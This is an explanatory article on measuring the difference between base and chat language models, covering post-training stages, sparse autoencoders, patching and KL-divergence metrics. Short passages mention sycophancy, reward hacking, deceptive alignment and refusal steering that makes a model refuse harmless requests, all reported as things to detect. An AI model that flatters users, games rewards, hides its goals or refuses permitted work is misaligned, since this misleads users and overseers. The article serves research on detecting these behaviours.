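# Closing the gap between the predictions of base and chat language models

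## Base models, chat models and what happens between input and prediction

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next in a text. Developers first train the model on this task alone, using trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. This produces a base model, which continues text. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a chat model, which answers users in a conversation.

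The two versions normally share an architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given the prompt "How do I make cheese?", a base model might well continue it like a forum post, with "I have two gallons of raw milk and no rennet, and the last batch went rubbery." Its chat version would give ingredients and steps. Both continuations are sensible, because people who ask a question online often go on to explain themselves, while in a chat model's training examples an answer follows the question. Post-training has therefore made tokens such as "I" less likely right after the question mark, and tokens such as "To" more likely. Researchers want to know which changes inside the model caused this shift.

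### From pretraining to post-training

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, describes pretraining as exposure to varied text from which the model learns which words tend to occur together. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, keeps the same next-token task but uses example conversations as the text, so the model learns to predict an answer after a question and a summary after a request for one. Developers can compute the loss, the penalty for poor predictions, over the whole conversation or only over the assistant's responses. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) computed it only over the responses, using 200,000 conversations (about 257 million tokens), half of them general chat and the rest science questions and software tasks.

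Reinforcement learning does without a fixed example text. The model generates a response, a scoring procedure gives it a reward, and training raises the probability of responses that score well. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the usual objective, which in simplified form is

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A positive β penalises drift from the reference model. Developers of reasoning models often set β to zero because a rule-based checker supplies the reward. No term in the objective then limits the drift.

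*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then continued training on 100 billion tokens of selected data, and then on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, then reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to choose settings.

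### From token to prediction

Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, h₀, which the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation in layer ℓ as

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the vector after the attention step has added its part. (They leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Attention mostly brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small neural network, transforms each position separately. Both only add to what is already there, so the vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed up to that point. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. In Gemma 2 2B, the small Google model in much of the research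 on base and chat differences, an activation between layers has 2,304 numbers.

After the last layer the model converts the activation into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "I", "My" and "To", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. If post-training raised the logit of "To" by 3 and left the other two unchanged, "To" would rise to 67%, "I" would drop to 24% and "My" to 9%. A change to one logit therefore shifts every probability. The full set of probabilities, called the next-token distribution, holds more information than the single token a model outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) builds a method on this, since fine-tuning can leave traces in the logits even where the output looks the same, and even on text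 unrelated to the behaviour that fine-tuning was meant to change.

### Giving both models the same text

Chat software wraps a user's message in a template before passing it to the model. In Gemma's format, a marker opens the user's turn, followed by the word "user" and the message, and a second marker closes the turn. The opening marker then appears again, followed by the word "model", and the response starts after that. These markers are template tokens, special vocabulary entries that do not appear in ordinary writing.

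A base model may not be able to handle chat-formatted prompts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), they made Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produce gibberish, so the experimenters used plain prompts for the base model and kept the template for the chat model. The word "philosophy", for instance, appeared in under 9% of the base model's responses and 34% of the chat model's. As the experimenters acknowledge, such a comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the template.

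Teacher forcing gives both models the same input. A researcher feeds them one finished text and records each model's distribution for the next token at every position. If each model wrote its own response instead, the two texts would diverge at the first differing token, and any later difference in prediction could come from the model or from what it had written so far. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used user requests from an existing dataset and responses that the chat model had written. This biases the comparison somewhat, since the base model has to predict text it would seldom have produced itself. Teacher forcing also leaves in the template tokens, which are unfamiliar to the base model. Some of the gap at those positions may reflect that unfamiliarity rather than anything specific that post-training taught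 about answering.

### Reading and changing activations

An activation is hard to read number by number, because a single number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite the activation as a sum of a few meaningful directions. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations they have collected from the model. Its encoder computes a list of strengths, its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation, and the remainder is the error:

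- encoder: f = σ(Wh + b)
- decoder: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c
- error: ε = h − ĥ

Each pair of a strength fⱼ and a direction dⱼ is a latent. W, b and c are learned along with the directions, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that sets most strengths to zero. There are usually several times as many latents as numbers in the activation, but only a few are active on any one token. Researchers find out what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

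In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second keeps the number of active latents down. Because the second term penalises strength itself, a latent can come out too weak even when its concept is plainly present. This will matter for two-model dictionaries, known as crosscoders. Later versions avoid the problem by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. The approach rests on the hypothesis that activations are, to a good approximation, sums of a few directions. Barez and colleagues note that between 10% and 50% of the latents in poorly tuned dictionaries may almost never activate. The error term can also carry information that the model uses.

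Finding a latent shows that some information is present, which is weaker than showing that the model uses it. For the stronger claim researchers intervene. In patching, they replace an activation with one from another run and let the rest of the model compute as usual:

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with h ← h̃)

M is any score read from the output, such as the difference between two logits. The replacement h̃ often comes from the same model on an altered prompt. It can also come from a different model, and base and chat versions suit this well because their activations have the same size. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activation and leave the rest of it alone:

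h̃ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtract the average on prompts it complies with. Adding v can make a model refuse harmless requests. This is good evidence that the direction affects refusal, though Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

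### Model diffing and why researchers do it

Model diffing is the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Researchers look for particular features or computations that training introduced, strengthened or repurposed, whereas older work scored how similar two networks' representations were overall.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) begin with an OpenAI model update that was absurdly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. They ask whether examining the model's internal changes could have revealed the problem before release. They link fine-tuning to sycophancy and other unwanted behaviours, including reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task, and deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones.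 They concede that base models probably show such behaviours too, but expect fine-tuning to change how often the behaviours appear and what triggers them.

Their second reason is that fine-tuning uses far less computation than pretraining, so its changes should be fewer and easier to understand than a whole model. The day counts for Olmo 3 fit the claim about computation, but a short stage of training can still have wide effects, so the changes may not be few or easy to understand. Dumas and colleagues tried one of the simplest diffing methods on Gemma 2 2B, taking a dictionary for the base model and looking for latents that were more active in the chat model. OpenAI researchers had used this method to trace misaligned behaviour in a fine-tuned model, but Dumas and colleagues found nothing interpretable on Gemma. One explanation they offer is that the base and chat models may be too different.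 Many studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the base model already has, but Minder and colleagues regard the evidence as inconclusive.

### Base models that have already seen conversations

Developers now often add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text in instruction format. The released "base" model may be the one produced by this stage. For many recent models, it is no longer accurate to assume, as the discussion above does, that the base model has not yet been taught to converse.

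Olmo 3 is the best documented example. Its 100 billion midtraining tokens include 1.1 billion from Tülu 3 (a dataset made for supervised fine-tuning), 5 billion from Flan (an older instruction collection), and roughly 8 billion of worked reasoning written by other models. Ettinger and colleagues added this material to prepare for post-training. In a test on an earlier mix, it also raised the base model's average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7.

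They left the template tokens out of midtraining. When they tried including them, the model began to emit the tokens in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answer. With the same template written in ordinary characters, the model scored 46. The released base model was therefore trained on plenty of assistant responses, but not on the template tokens that surround them in a chat.

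Other developers, by contrast, have introduced chat formatting before post-training. The pretraining data for the Japanese model PLaMo 2 included question-and-answer data and the model's turn separator, a dedicated token. According to *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), this already gave the model some chat ability. The midtraining data in *EngGPT2* (2026) came from post-training collections that the developers had already formatted with their chat template.

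When training data are secret, researchers have to infer their contents from the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions without a template and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it nearly pure. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% across five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 23.8% when given four worked examples first, although base models normally benefit from examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen2.5 models on questions joined directly to their answers. This is unconfirmed, but it fits the results well, and Alibaba has acknowledged using question-and-answer data from chat models to pretrain the mathematics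 versions.

Even without deliberate midtraining, base models can learn from chatbot output, because web text now contains a lot of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its base model because newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, might have been trained on other models' writing. Gemma 2 2B may also have been trained on chatbot output. When Dumas and colleagues replaced some of the base model's layers with chat layers and asked the result who had trained it, it named ChatGPT and OpenAI. They presume that the base model learned this association from its training data, though it could have come from news articles about ChatGPT as easily as from transcripts.

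A comparison of base and chat models measures what changed after a particular release point, and the amount of conversational data used before that point varies between model families. If a base model has already learned to answer questions, the comparison does not show that ability, because both models have it. A small difference on some behaviour could mean that ordinary web text was enough to produce it, or that the developers had trained the base model on chat data, and outsiders usually cannot tell which. They can check with Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute released the checkpoint from the end of every stage, including the one before instruction data was added.

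## Measuring the difference with KL divergence

When the base and chat models read the same text, every position yields two probability distributions over the vocabulary. To state how large the difference is, or how much of it an intervention removes, researchers have to turn each pair of distributions into a number. Most use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two next-token distributions P and Q it is

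KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that P and Q give to token i. The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio for each token and averages these logarithms, using P's probabilities as weights. The result is zero when P and Q are equal, positive otherwise, and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

### A three-token example

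Suppose the vocabulary for the earlier question about making cheese contains only "To", "I" and "My". The base model gives substantial probability to both "To" and "I", and post-training reduces the probability of "I" to almost zero.

| Token | Chat | Base | Term in KL(chat ‖ base) | Term in KL(base ‖ chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 | −0.34 |
| "I" | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.04 | 1.91 |
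| "My" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.62 | 1.57 |

The two directions differ because of the token "I", which has probability 0.49 under the base model and 0.01 under the chat model, a factor of 49. KL(chat ‖ base) weights the log of this ratio by 0.01, so "I" adds little to the total. KL(base ‖ chat) weights it by 0.49, and "I" outweighs everything else. In general, KL(chat ‖ base) is large when the chat model's likely tokens are improbable under the base model, while KL(base ‖ chat) is large when post-training has nearly eliminated something the base model would often have written.

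### KL recovery

Now suppose that a researcher changes the base model's activations and the resulting distribution is (0.80, 0.19, 0.01). KL recovery is the share of the original divergence that has gone:

KL recovery = 1 − (KL after the intervention) / (KL before it)

KL falls from 0.62 to 0.17 with the chat distribution first, a recovery of 73%, and from 1.57 to 0.40 with the chat distribution second, a recovery of 75%. A recovery of 100% means the prediction equals the chat model's, and a negative recovery means the intervention increased the KL.

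The two directions agree here, but they won't always. If the intervention had produced 0.99 for "To", 0.01 for "I" and one in a billion for "My", recovery would be 99% under KL(patched ‖ chat) but only 76% under KL(chat ‖ patched). The second figure is lower because the chat model gives "My" a probability of 0.01, and KL(chat ‖ patched) is sensitive to the patched distribution giving it almost none.

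Percentages also depend on the baseline. Minder and colleagues patch the base model's middle-layer activation into the chat model and use the KL of the resulting hybrid as their "before" value. This value measures how the difference that has built up by the middle layer affects the output through the chat model's later layers. It does not measure the full gap between the two models, so percentages computed from these two baselines cannot be compared.

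### Which divergence researchers choose

Minder and colleagues use KL(patched ‖ chat). In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) put the chat model first and use KL(aligned ‖ base), where "aligned" means the chat model. They use this divergence both to measure the gap between the two models and to train a modified output layer for the base model that narrows the gap.

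The direction of KL also matters when it is used as a training objective. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that when a student model learns to imitate a teacher, KL(student ‖ teacher) rises if the student produces tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, but it barely registers good alternatives that the student never tries. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tested both directions by training a small Qwen3 base model on Qwen3 chat models of several sizes. With every teacher, KL(teacher ‖ student) left the student spreading its probability over more tokens, and KL(student ‖ teacher) concentrated it on fewer. Changing whether the student trained on its own text or other text had an effect two to three times smaller. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is consistent. An intervention trained on one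 direction of KL will therefore probably look better when evaluated in that direction.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team of what reinforcement learning changes in a base model, avoid choosing a direction. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

JS = ½ KL(base ‖ M) + ½ KL(trained ‖ M), where M = ½ (base + trained)

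They give three reasons for choosing Jensen-Shannon divergence over KL. It is symmetric, and it never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats), so extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows, where KL can be infinite. This matters for their data because they compare distributions after top-p truncation, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability and sets the rest to zero.

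In the cheese example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between base and chat is 0.19, and it falls to 0.05 after the (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) intervention, a recovery of 71%. Because this measure has an upper limit, however, it barely distinguishes an unlikely token from an extremely unlikely one. If post-training had reduced the probability of "I" to one in a million instead of one in a hundred, and "To" had taken up the difference, KL(base ‖ chat) would rise from 1.57 to about 6.1, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence would rise only from 0.19 to 0.21. This insensitivity can be useful for some questions, but in a study of refusals, where post-training may aim to make certain continuations extremely rare, it could hide much of the change.

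KL is often computed from truncated distributions because full ones take up so much storage. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), which evaluates compressed models, reports that the full next-token distribution of one Qwen model takes about 485 kilobytes per position, while a list of the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes. If a token on the original model's list is missing from the compressed model's list, the method substitutes a fixed minimum probability to keep KL finite. This substitution should have little effect when the two models' predictions are close. Base and chat models differ more, and the arbitrary minimum could determine much of the result at the positions where they differ most.

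### From one token to a whole response

A language model also gives a probability to each complete response, the product of its token probabilities. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, start from the KL divergence between two models over all possible responses. Nobody can add up infinitely many responses, but a chain rule connects this quantity to the per-token values:

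KL over responses = E over y ∼ P [ Σₜ KL( P(· | y before t) ‖ Q(· | y before t) ) ]

The KL divergence over full responses is the sum of the per-token KL at each position in a response, averaged over responses sampled from P. Because this sum grows with response length, studies of base and chat models usually report the mean per token.

The KL can be estimated with less computation by using only the sampled tokens and calculating log P(y) − log Q(y) for each response. This is correct on average, but a single estimate can be negative, which a true KL never is. Using the complete distribution at each position removes that problem and never increases the variance. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods on a GPT-2 model before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews. Both gave a KL of 6.76 per response, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the sampled-token estimate and 0.11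 for the complete-distribution one. A popular alternative adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to the log ratio so that no estimate is negative. It gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the sample occasionally included negative reviews, which fine-tuning had made rare and for which Q(y)/P(y) is enormous. Teacher forcing already supplies the complete distributions, so there is little reason to use the noisier estimates when comparing base and chat models.

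Rounding can produce negative values too. When two distributions differ by a small relative amount δ, their KL is of the order of δ², but standard code computes it from much larger terms that nearly cancel. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared a small Qwen chat model with two 8-bit copies that behave almost identically. In 16-bit arithmetic, the standard PyTorch function returned a negative KL at 30% of tokens for one copy and 12% for the other, and understated the mean by 19% and 4%. Setting negative values to zero does not fix the other errors. Correcting the function did not help much, because the probabilities passed to it had already lost precision. Yang and colleagues recommend computing KL from the logits. Averages of several tenths of a nat, the size that Minder and colleagues report, should be safe, but the effect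 of a single latent may be too small to distinguish from the error.

### Whose text the models read

The chain rule holds only for text sampled from P. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) treats the source of the text and the direction of KL as separate choices. The source determines which contexts the comparison covers, and the direction determines how it weights the next token within each context.

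The choice of text can change the result a great deal. Extend the cheese example by one token, and suppose that KL(chat ‖ base) for the second token is 0.1 after "To" or "My" but 2 after "I", because a chat model has little practice at continuing a user's story. The expected total over both tokens is then:

- on chat responses: 0.62 + 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.74
- on base responses: 0.62 + 0.50 × 0.1 + 0.49 × 2 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.65

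Both lines use the same models and the same direction, but only the first total is the KL divergence from chat to base over whole responses.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) puts the model that wrote the text first in the KL, so it scores the base model's completions with KL(base ‖ trained) and the trained model's completions with KL(trained ‖ base). Minder and colleagues compute KL(patched ‖ chat), which puts the patched model first even though the chat model wrote the responses. Their average describes well how the patched model's predictions differ along chat-style text, but it does not equal the KL over whole responses in either direction. If the patched model wrote its own response, it might soon reach contexts that the measurement did not cover. Meng and colleagues also score text from the trained model, and they present the result as how far the base model would have to adapt to follow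 that text.

When the text comes from a different model, Amini and colleagues correct the estimate by multiplying each response's value by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. This works best when the models are similar, as with successive versions during training. For long responses from a chat model, the ratio can become so extreme that a few responses determine the whole estimate.

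A third option is to use text that neither model wrote. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, scored 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, with many models and used the approximation

2 · KL(P, Q) ≈ variance over texts x of [ log P(x) − log Q(x) ]

This estimate needs only one number per model and text, so it works for models with different vocabularies. The variance is the same whichever model comes first, so the estimate cannot show whether the KL divergence differs between the two directions. The median was 0.40 bits per byte for 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, 0.95 for random pairs of the same type, and 2.2 for random pairs of different types.

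Fine-tuning looks modest by this measure, but so does 8-bit compression, which hardly affects behaviour and had a median of 0.44. Passages from a pretraining corpus contain few places where a model must decide how to answer a user, so measurements on them may miss much of what chat training changed. Kishino and colleagues did not test other kinds of text. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) applies the method to prompts and responses, using each model's own chat template. That text is more relevant, but any difference between templates also affects the comparison.

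### What an average over positions conceals

A mean KL of 0.1 nats over 100 tokens could come from a value of 0.1 at every position, or from 1 nat at ten positions and nothing at the other ninety. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measures this concentration with the ratio

J = mean of √KLₜ / √(mean of KLₜ)

where KLₜ is the value at position t. J is 1 when all positions are equal and falls as fewer positions carry the total. It would be 1 for the even case just described and 0.32 for the uneven one. Across compressed copies of open models, J was typically 0.38 on school mathematics solutions and 0.75 on encyclopedia text. In the mathematics most tokens are nearly certain, and a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence.

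As a result, the same KL value can correspond to different numbers of changed predictions on different texts. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed top tokens differed by at least 10%. With the same original model and text, the compressed model with more changes had the lower KL in only 0.2% of pairs. This rose to 8.1% across different texts for one original model, and to 10.8% across different models and texts.

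KL recovery has the same problem, because researchers usually divide one average by another. Suppose the divergence starts at 1 nat at ten positions and 0.01 nats at ninety others. An intervention that removes 90% of the divergence at the ten and none at the ninety has a recovery of 83%. Averaging the recovery at each position instead gives 9%. Both calculations are valid, but the usual one mainly describes the positions where the models differed most to begin with.

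For chat models, the KL tends to be highest early in the response. Minder and colleagues found that it was more than three times higher over the first nine tokens they scored than over full responses, so they report the two separately. They start scoring at the second token because one of their interventions makes the first almost perfect by construction. Chen and colleagues plot KL against position, which shows directly where an intervention worked.

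### Top-token agreement, rank and accuracy

A simpler measure is how often the two models have the same most probable token. Chen and colleagues call a position where they differ a token shift, and Felicio calls the share of such positions the flip rate. This measure is easy to interpret, especially for a model that always outputs its top token, but it ignores the rest of the distribution. In the cheese example, "To" ranks first for both models, so they agree despite a KL of 0.62. But if a distribution moved from (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) to (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the top token would change even though the KL was only 0.0002.

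The first kind of disagreement is common in real models. Meng and colleagues looked at positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a base model and its reinforcement-learning version exceeded 0.1. At around 30% of them, both models had the same top token. Training had changed the model's confidence or its ranking of the alternatives, and a count of changed top tokens would have missed this.

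Total variation lies between the two measures. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Felicio found that it predicts the flip rate well under compression, with a median ratio of flips to total variation of 1.05 over 802 altered copies of 19 models. The analysis did not cover fine-tuning, and Felicio cautions against assuming the result carries over. The reasoning depends on changes that push logits in no particular direction, whereas post-training pushes them towards particular kinds of answer.

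A high KL recovery can leave more of the predictions changed than the percentage suggests. In the cheese example, total variation falls from 0.48 to 0.18, a recovery of 63%, compared with 73% or 75% for KL. For small differences, KL grows with the square of the change in logits, so halving that change removes about three quarters of the KL. Felicio observed the same effect with a compression method that trains the model to tolerate lower precision. Compared with ordinary compression, the method reduced KL to between 29% and 57% of its value, but the flip rate only to between 55% and 77%.

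Token rank also indicates how unexpected the new choice is. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had a fine-tuned model write a response and looked up each token's rank in the base model's predictions. They trained one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics in several ways. The average shift in rank was 10.6 places after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions without extended reasoning, and 0.98 after reinforcement learning. Like a mean KL, a mean rank shift can hide how the change is spread across tokens, because one token that drops from first place to thousandth counts as much as 999 tokens that each drop by one place. It also does not show how much probability moved.

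The two models ranked in the same order by KL divergence in that experiment. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it was 0.372 for the supervised model and 0.084 for the reinforcement-learning model. The base model solved 60.4% of those problems, the supervised model 77.2% and the reinforcement-learning model 87.8%, so the model that had moved less from its base had improved more.

Two models with the same KL divergence from the original can perform very differently. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma 3 4B, matched so that both gave a KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. The other method, Wanda, chose weights by both their size and how active their inputs were, and it raised accuracy by 4.8 points.

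## Where the predictions differ, and what changes at the output can do

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the tokens on which a base model and its chat version disagree, which the average KL between them does not show. They had the chat model answer a question, always taking its most probable token, and used teacher forcing to find each token's rank in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token also ranked first for the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. Several later studies build on this method.

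They ran this on 1,000 questions with Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, and its chat version. The two models had the same top token at 77.7% of positions. At another 14.5%, the chat model's top token ranked second or third for the base model, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They also compared Llama 2 7B with Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of it, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for all three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% their other figures imply for Llama 2 Chat.

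Most shifted tokens set the tone or structure of a response. "Thank" and "Hello" open it politely, "Here" often leads into a list, "However" and "cannot" introduce a warning or a refusal, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", starts a closing reminder. Most words that carried facts were unshifted. In one response about dogs, these included the answer, "Chihuahua", and details of the breed's weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge in a chat model's answers comes mainly from pretraining.

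The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. The base model is continuing a response that the chat model began, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" already indicates what kind of text should follow. Many tokens in any text are also easy to predict, such as those in the second half of a long word, so two models can agree on most tokens without having learned the same things. The 77.7% would be more informative alongside the same measurement for two unrelated models.

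### Changing the style with a prompt

If chat training mainly teaches a style, a prompt should be able to supply it. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which consists of general instructions and three example questions, with answers in the polite, list-heavy manner of a chat model. It takes up 1,011 tokens and involves no training. OpenAI models then graded responses to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The averages were:

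| Model | Base, simple template | Base with URIAL | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B (compressed) | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The style of the examples made much of the difference. With ordinary examples in a plain style, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. Lin and colleagues still expected that developers would need to train models for coding, mathematics and agents that act over many steps.

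*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL on more base models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that had supplied only 8% of the questions in URIAL's original test. On the first turn, the prompted models scored respectably, but only Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used, matched their official instruction-tuned versions. On the second turn, the prompted models did much worse, possibly because each of URIAL's examples contains a single exchange.

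### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Chunting Zhou and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2023, after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model called LIMA on just 1,000 examples and getting surprisingly good responses. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (here roughly the same as post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with people.

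*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so supporters and critics could each interpret the hypothesis to suit themselves. One interpretation is that a model that already has a capability should need very little training to show it fully. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested this on tasks such as mathematics and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Answer style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law in the number of examples, mostly because reasoning improved.

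In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert accepts that post-training draws out and amplifies useful behaviour in the base model, but he calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that post-training once dealt mostly with style but now also changes behaviour, as with the long chains of thought that reasoning models write. These two positions are compatible if drawing out a behaviour can be a large change.

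*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a more useful distinction. Post-training elicits a capability when it raises the probability of behaviour the base model could already reach, and creates one when it widens the range of behaviour the model can reach. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Good demonstrations may teach a model something it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drift may only make existing behaviour more likely.

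### How the difference changes along a response

Lin and colleagues also plotted the difference by token position. The average KL divergence fell as the response went on, and the base model's probability for the chat model's token rose, in some places almost to 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's token had an average rank below five in the base model's predictions. This could be partly because the base model has more chat-style text to condition on as the response grows.

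Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a similar curve on text that neither model had written. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write answers that complied with 330 harmful requests. The KL between base and chat models was much higher over the first few response tokens than later, for both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. So the fall in KL doesn't depend on the chat model having written the text, though it may depend on what the text says. At the first token, a chat model predicts a refusal. Once the answer is well under way, both models are likely to predict that it will continue.

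Reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a slightly different curve. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues found that the average difference was largest at the start of a response, smaller in the middle, and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. In individual responses, large differences were scattered throughout. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was also greatest near the start, but it stayed high for the whole response.

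### Where reinforcement learning changes the predictions

Meng and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning to give correct mathematical answers. One version was trained with SimpleRL, which set fairly strict limits on how far training could move the model. The other was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets a token's probability rise further in a single update. They sampled 32 responses to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and compared the base and trained models' predictions along the trained model's responses.

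On the 2024 problems, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Some of this sparsity could come from top-p truncation, which the main analysis set at 70%. If one model gives a token 75% and the other gives it 99%, both truncated distributions contain only that token and the divergence is zero. But the changes were still sparse when Meng and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions.

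Numbers and operators seldom changed, while connecting words and terms used in reasoning changed more often. In Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model, the shifted tokens were likewise mainly words such as "But" and "So". However, the word itself is a poor guide to whether a position changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions in Meng and colleagues' data, yet it had hardly changed at most of its occurrences. The options at that point in the text probably mattered more. SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the base model had been uncertain, while DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

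Even where the models clearly differed, the trained model's top token was usually one the base model also ranked highly. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, it was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly selects among the base model's existing candidates, though they allow that the few unlikely tokens it promotes may matter for reasoning.

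Supervised fine-tuning made much broader changes than reinforcement learning. Training the same base model on 42,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 changed the predictions at many more positions. The changes were larger, and more of the new top tokens came from outside the base model's top three. With equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps, the relative change in the weights was also larger after supervised fine-tuning, by a factor of 2.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 6.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

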